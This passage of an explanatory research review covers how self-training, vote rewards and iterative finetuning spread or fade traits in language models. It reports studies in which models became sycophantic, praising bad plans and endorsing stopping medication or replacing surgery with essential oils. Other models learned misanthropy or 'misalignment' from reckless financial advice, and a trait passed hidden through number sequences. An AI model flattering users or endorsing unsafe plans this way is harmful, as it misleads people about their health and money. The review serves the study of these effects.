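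Since these problems contributed nothing to the updates, the repairs must have come from training on other problems. The model may not have learned any new mathematics, though. Making it favor its most likely tokens more strongly can change which final answer is most common, for instance by removing occasional errors that had turned right answers into various wrong ones. Taking the original model's majority vote at a lower sampling temperature would show how many of the 13 repairs need no training.

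*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) also reports wrong majority answers becoming correct. It uses a version of on-policy self-distillation that needs no labels. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and a frozen teacher copy receives the most confident of those that reach the majority answer. Training covers all 32 solutions, including those that reach other answers.

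On 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 66.0% to 76.5% and the accuracy of its majority vote from 83.1% to 85.5%. Three majorities changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The counts were 3 and 2 on AIME 2024, and 13 and 8 on GPQA Diamond. Across the three benchmarks, 19 majorities became right and 11 became wrong. A gap at least this large would arise about one time in five if both directions were equally likely, so these changes alone are weak evidence.

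A control experiment gives better evidence of what carries over between prompts. When the teacher received the majority solution to a different problem, average accuracy on the AMC still rose to 69.9%, while a placeholder with no content left it at 66.6%. More than a third of the gain therefore did not depend on the majority answer to the problem being solved. The model trained on AMC problems also improved by 5 points on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark.

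The majority within each problem still mattered. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results from three models and several benchmarks and grouped them by the model's original vote.

| Original majority | Results | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with less than half the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 |
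| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

Accuracy fell on problems where the model was confidently wrong, as the prompt-by-prompt account predicts. It rose slightly on problems where a wrong answer had only a weak lead, even though the teacher received a wrong solution to them. Training on other problems could explain this rise, but so could useful steps within the wrong solution.

### Where the cancellation runs out

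Vote training can end with a different result from training with correct labels, even when every update points in the right direction. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with correct labels. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not clearly close the gap in a shorter comparison, so scattered errors within a batch are probably not the main cause.

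Part of the cause may be that the errors of successive steps are slightly related. Their average cosine between steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct-label gradients. Over nine steps, the total error grew a little faster than it would have with unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues warn that this could matter more in a longer run.

Sharpening toward wrong answers also continued during vote training. The gap between the vote reward and actual accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points, but stayed at 9 to 10 when the model was trained on correct labels. Each training problem appeared only once, so decisiveness apparently spreads from prompt to prompt even when particular wrong answers do not, as in the first pass of the large runs by He and colleagues.

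Wilson and colleagues did two runs per reward, each only 26 steps long, on one model from a family that improves even with uninformative rewards. They also compared raw gradients, but the training optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient, which could change the update's direction. Their results therefore do not contradict the collapse that He and colleagues observed over hundreds of steps.

Training repeatedly on a fixed set of problems is a harder case. If the gradients stay roughly the same from pass to pass, ten passes multiply both the errors and the correct signal by ten, so their ratio does not improve. Only new problems help the errors cancel. In three models, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common part of the correct signal overtakes the scattered part at 37 to 66 prompts, but an AIME exam set has only 30. In a study of the reliability of majority votes, Wang and colleagues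 trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where nearly all of its votes were wrong. The samples became almost unanimous, and accuracy fell to zero because there was little correct signal to outweigh the errors.

But the number of problems can't be the whole explanation. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on them repeatedly. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the 500 problems of MATH-500, it classed 53.8% as degraded and 0.2% as newly learned, although average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% degraded.

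One possible reason is that the helpful gradients from other prompts shrink once the model has learned what the problems have in common, such as a readable format. But the gradient from a problem's own wrong vote continues on every pass until the samples are unanimous. Lin and colleagues found that a wrong majority rarely reversed once it had become firm.

### A batch of one

When He and colleagues trained on a single problem, the whole update came from that problem's gradient, so no gradients from other problems could counteract a wrong answer. This is consistent with their finding that training mostly reinforced the initial answer.

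The same reasoning can explain why training on a problem with a wrong answer corrected two other problems. A prompt's gradient can be written as

gᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the part common to all prompts and ξᵢ is specific to one. Wilson and colleagues estimate that μ accounts for only 2% to 3% of the squared length of a typical correct-label gradient in the two Qwen3 models. On the training problem itself, ξᵢ dominates and entrenches the wrong answer. On other problems it has no consistent effect, so the small common part can decide the outcome if training repeats it for long enough.

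He and colleagues used a confidence reward in these runs, so the common part of its update may not resemble that of correct labels. The two may still be close, since Wilson and colleagues tested a related confidence reward on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that its expected update had a cosine of 0.90 with the correct-label update. He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong majorities fits the same explanation.

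### Which traits could cross from one context to another

Wilson and colleagues studied right and wrong answers, so applying their argument to behavioral traits is an inference. A vote for 12 on one problem has little in common with a vote for 7/3 on another, but a push toward writing Python is much the same on both. Training toward a style that looks alike across prompts is therefore likely to move the parameters in a similar direction on each prompt. This could spread the style to contexts where it was not favored, which may be part of why Python reasoning spread to problems that a model had first answered in plain language. A tendency specific to one prompt, such as slightly favoring one wrong date, is not reinforced by other prompts in this way and may be lost among their effects.

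Agreement with users could behave like a style. In the earlier example, users are split evenly between options A and B, and the model usually agrees with whichever option the user favors. A vote reward then pushes the model toward A for half the users and toward B for the other half. Any general push toward A or B cancels out across the batch, but the push toward agreeing with the user adds up. Training could then increase agreement even with users where the model had been undecided.

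A shared direction does not necessarily favor the behavior that is most common overall. Suppose that training can only shift a trait's log-odds by the same amount in every context, and that the vote is on the trait itself. If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, each context pushes the shared shift in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's probability in that context. This is the same factor as in the covariance rule for sycophancy, and it gives the most weight to contexts where p is near one half. The shift stops when the upward and downward pushes balance. The table applies this to the three invented traits from the earlier arithmetic.

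| Invented trait | Share of contexts | Start | After the shared shift | Each context to its own majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 80% | 55% | 94% | 100% |
| Follow-up questions | 20% | 5% | 39% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 80% | 45% | 6% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 20% | 95% | 61% | 100% |
| Agreeing with mistakes | 5% | 60% | 65% | 100% |
| Agreeing with mistakes | 95% | 1% | 1.2% | 0% |

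Follow-up questions start as the minority behavior overall, at 45%, but become more common even in contexts where they were clearly the minority. Lists start as the majority behavior, at 55%, but become less common even in contexts where they were the norm. Agreement with mistakes hardly changes, because a strong push from a few herbal remedy conversations offsets a weak, opposite push from a great many others. Real training can also adjust contexts separately, so its results should fall between the last two columns.

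The best evidence that sycophancy spreads from one context to another comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on other subjects, including finance, security and sports. The models were about as sycophantic on the new subjects as on the one they were trained on. Unsafe advice spread less. Updating only a model's last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice further but made no clear difference to sycophancy.

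Every training answer in these experiments showed the trait, whereas in self-distillation some contexts would push against it. The experiments also used ordinary questions rather than ones written to bring out sycophancy, so the trait that spread may have been closer to a flattering manner than to agreement with a user's stated mistake.

Sycophancy may also have more than one shared direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) examines detectors of sycophancy in a model's internal activations. The detectors worked well across similar datasets, but the datasets formed two clusters, and detectors trained on one cluster did poorly on the other. If training follows the same division, strengthening one kind of sycophancy could leave the other almost unchanged.

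## Seven traits passed through successive generations of models

A trait that grows slightly in one round of self-training could become dominant after many. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave a model a trait and then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. In most of their runs, the trait held steady or faded.

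### Three ways to train the next model

The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and "misalignment" learned from examples of reckless financial advice. To instill a trait, the researchers trained a model on a small set of seed examples that expressed it strongly. In one sycophancy example, the assistant congratulates a user who has decided to replace all their books with rocks.

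In supervised fine-tuning, the seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model learned to imitate the answers. That copy then wrote the answers for the next cycle, so only text passed from one model to the next. Synthetic-document training worked the same way, except that the models wrote free-form documents from neutral opening lines. These documents were a small-scale stand-in for AI-written web text in the training data of future models.

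The third method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model. In the main version, each cycle continued training the newest model instead of starting again from a fresh copy.

After each cycle, the model answered 12 test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers for the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplified if its average score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

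### Rare growth from imitation, reliable growth from preference

In supervised fine-tuning, traits seldom grew, and small changes could reverse the outcome. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 sampled answers per cycle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct became much "luckier" over the cycles, but with 26 seed examples the trait almost disappeared by cycle 6. The bliss trait stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

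Two extra examples of a trait should not make it fade, so the difference was probably luck. To see how often growth would repeat, Roe and colleagues took settings in which a trait had grown and reran them with new random numbers. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the original seed model, and in 36 of those 43 the trait was hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs.

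Part of that gap comes from the seeding step. For hopelessness, using 16 seed examples instead of 14 raised the seed model's score from about 5 to more than 40. A retrained seed model could therefore easily start with almost none of the trait, leaving little for later cycles to amplify.

Synthetic-document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. The trials covered three traits and four models. Training amplified bliss and pessimism about Nvidia in five trials each, and misalignment in two. The rule for amplification uses the highest score from cycle 4 onward, so noise in the scoring could account for some of these cases. It doesn't account for all of them, because one case of misalignment reappeared under several other batch sizes and learning rates.

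Most models whose trait grew stronger also became less coherent. One model with the "lucky" trait ended up writing little except strings of emojis, and one with the "hopeless" trait kept repeating "I'm sorry". Misaligned documents became short, repetitive insults.

DPO amplified traits much more reliably when each cycle continued from the newest model. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely. The lucky trait grew in every run of the main sweep with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences became much shorter.

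When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, most of this growth disappeared. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed constant through each cycle, but its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

### Sycophancy

Most of the sycophancy results are in the paper's appendix, and all of them come from supervised fine-tuning. Most of the 12 test prompts present a bad plan, such as maxing out every credit card to pay for a trip to Bali, and invite approval. Before seeding, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored about 23 on these prompts and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 20.

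Sycophancy grew strongly in some Qwen runs that began with 18 or 26 seed examples. Some Llama runs with 16 or 18 examples kept high sycophancy scores through cycle 6. The models began to repeat a formula of praise ("You're not just X, you're Y") and endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Their answers still read fluently, so incoherence, which exposed other amplified traits, would be a weaker warning sign of sycophancy.

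This growth was also hard to reproduce. It recurred in 5 of 40 runs with the original seed models, all in one of the four settings tested, and in no runs with retrained seed models.

A summary on the forum LessWrong, *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, lists sycophancy among the traits that DPO amplified, but the paper's DPO experiments cover only lucky, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy. The paper's prediction is that sycophancy is a natural candidate for such amplification because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

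### Why imitation fades and preference compounds

Plain sampling leaves a trait's expected rate unchanged, so a model that imitated its predecessor perfectly would on average show the trait just as often. Restarting adds a pull in one direction, because whatever the new model fails to learn leaves it closer to the initial model. Suppose that each cycle closes a share c of the gap between the initial rate p₀ and the predecessor's rate:

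new rate = p₀ + c · (old rate − p₀)

After ten cycles, a fraction c¹⁰ of the trait's excess over the initial rate remains, which is 90% if c is 0.99 but only 35% if c is 0.9. More training text should bring c closer to 1, which would explain why bliss held steady with 250 or more answers per cycle.

With small samples, the share of answers that show a trait varies by chance. If half of a model's answers show the trait, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The steep response to seed examples suggests that a few extra answers with the trait could greatly raise the next model's score, and a few missing ones could nearly eliminate the trait.

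All this assumes that the samples are independent, but the software that generates them can make them dependent. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on its own text for three generations. When every request in every generation used the same random seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15%. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed above 99%. Reusing the seed repeats the same random draws, so the phrases favored by chance in one generation are favored again in the next, after training has already made them more likely. A rapid loss of variety in self-training can therefore come from the sampler.

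DPO adds a push that imitation lacks. Let L be the log-odds of the trait on some prompt, and suppose that answers differ only in whether they show it. The DPO loss is then lowest at

L(new) = L(start) + s · (L(newest) − L(initial))

where L(start) belongs to the model from which the cycle starts and s is the strength (Roe and colleagues write 1/s as β). Their values of s ranged from 2.5 to 40, but a typical cycle made one pass over at most 160 pairs and probably covered only a small part of this distance. The table assumes an effective strength of 0.5 and an invented trait that seeding has raised from 10% to 20%.

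| Each cycle starts from | Seed model | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model | 20% | 27% | 41% | 63% | 87% |
| The initial model | 20% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 10% |

Continuing multiplies the distance from the initial model by 1.5 in every cycle, while restarting halves it. This also fits the real runs, in which early DPO models scored close to the initial model before the trait rose sharply. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related danger when the preferences are noisy, which is that a cycle starting from the newest model partly optimizes for that model's errors.

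Under this formula, preferring the newest model's answers amplifies any change in a trait's frequency since the initial model, whether or not most answers show the trait within the prompt or overall. The trait in the table grows from a small minority because the newest model shows it more often than the initial model did. On a prompt where seeding had lowered a trait from 80% to 70%, the same training would lower it further, even though most answers there still showed it.

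The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer, also suggests that the growth under DPO was not sharpening. Sharpening would have lowered the branching factor from the start, but Roe and colleagues found that it rose along with the lucky trait and fell only in runs that became incoherent.

Traits grew reliably only when each cycle continued from the newest model and training favored newer answers over older ones. Continuing alone does not amplify a trait. In supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness followed much the same erratic pattern whether cycles continued or restarted. Synthetic-document training without restarts produced no significant growth in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Liu and Han likewise found that variety and fluency in StableLM-2-1.6B matched whether training continued or restarted.

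### What an average over 12 prompts can hide

Roe and colleagues' results are averages across 12 prompts, and an average can stay level while the scores on individual prompts change a lot. Suppose a trait scores 60 on six prompts and 40 on the other six. If training pushes the first six to 100 and the rest to 1, the average only goes from 50 to 50.5. Under the 15-point rule, the trait counts as steady even though its score on every prompt has moved to an extreme. The rule also can't detect a large change on a single prompt, because even a rise from 1 to 100 adds only 8.25 points to the average.

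The paper lists the 12 test prompts for six of the seven traits, but it gives no scores for individual prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer separately, so the researchers could have reported them. Even those scores would not show how often the trait appeared on each prompt, because an average of 50 could mean that every answer was moderately sycophantic or that half were extremely so. Telling these apart would require repeated samples and a yes-or-no judgment of each answer.

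Runs that end near either extreme are more informative, since an average close to 1 or 100 leaves little room for differences between prompts. The lucky trait nearly vanished in one run and reached roughly the maximum in another, so in each run almost all the prompts must have moved in the same direction. Shared parameters could explain this, but so could prompts similar enough to have the same majority.

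Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do give counts by prompt in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the owl when users asked for an animal, then passed each copy's preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences that its predecessor had written. Owls appeared in all of the three trained copies' test answers, in 55.6% of answers after one generation and in 21.1% after ten.

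By the tenth generation, with three answers per prompt, owls appeared on 6, 7 and 9 of the 20 test prompts in the three lines. If the rate had been the same on every prompt, they would have appeared on about 10, 9 and 12. The preference therefore seems to have survived much better on some prompts than on others, a difference that can't be seen in the average of 21.1%.

That average also depends on the default system prompt, an instruction that users never see and that comes before their message. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted toward the first models' preference. A score of zero in one set of contexts is therefore weak evidence that a trait has gone.

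### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Amplification* that a right-leaning slant grew over generations in a setting that looks much like supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 US political news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained ten further generations, each on articles written by the one before. A classifier labeled 53.7% of the first model's articles as right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then leveled off.

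The designs differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Roe and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters | GPT-2 |
| Origin of the trait | Seed examples that express it strongly | A lean that remained after training on balanced articles |
| Text for the next model | Random samples | Deterministic output |
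| Each generation starts from | The initial model, in most runs | Not clearly stated |
| Measure | Average score on 12 prompts | Share of 1,518 articles |

How each model generated text may matter most. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation to make their results reproducible. That usually means greedy decoding, which would favor the local majority at every token.

Their own simulation shows the effect of such a tilt. A simple probability distribution stayed stable when they repeatedly fitted it to samples from its previous version. When they gave more weight to samples that were more likely under the previous version, the distribution narrowed around a single peak. Weighting samples by their own probability is the same as applying the temperature rule with T = 0.5.

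Sharpening within each context still can't fully explain the political drift. A deterministic model writes one fixed article for each set of prompts. If training only reinforced that article, the next generation would write it again, and the right-leaning share would stay at 53.7%. Training on articles from some contexts must therefore have changed what the model wrote in others. This was likely because the models generated text from passages of real articles, but the training articles didn't include those passages.

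The most common leaning overall grew, which matches the overall-majority forecast. When the researchers began with only centrist articles, the centrist share also grew, from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even though a tenth of the real articles stayed in every round of training. In the balanced experiment, by contrast, keeping a tenth of the real articles brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by generation 10.

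The later figures from the main run are less reliable because by generation 10 much of the text had become repetitive ("the president the president"), and the classifier still had to label it. The centrist experiment is better evidence on this point because the real articles prevented this repetition.

The political results are averages too, but each generated article corresponds to a real one, so individual changes are easy to follow. Wang and colleagues traced one NBC News piece about Donald Trump and immigration. The classifier labeled the first model's version centrist and the generation 4 version right-leaning. Counting such switches in both directions across all 1,518 articles would show whether a smaller number moved the other way as the right-leaning share grew.
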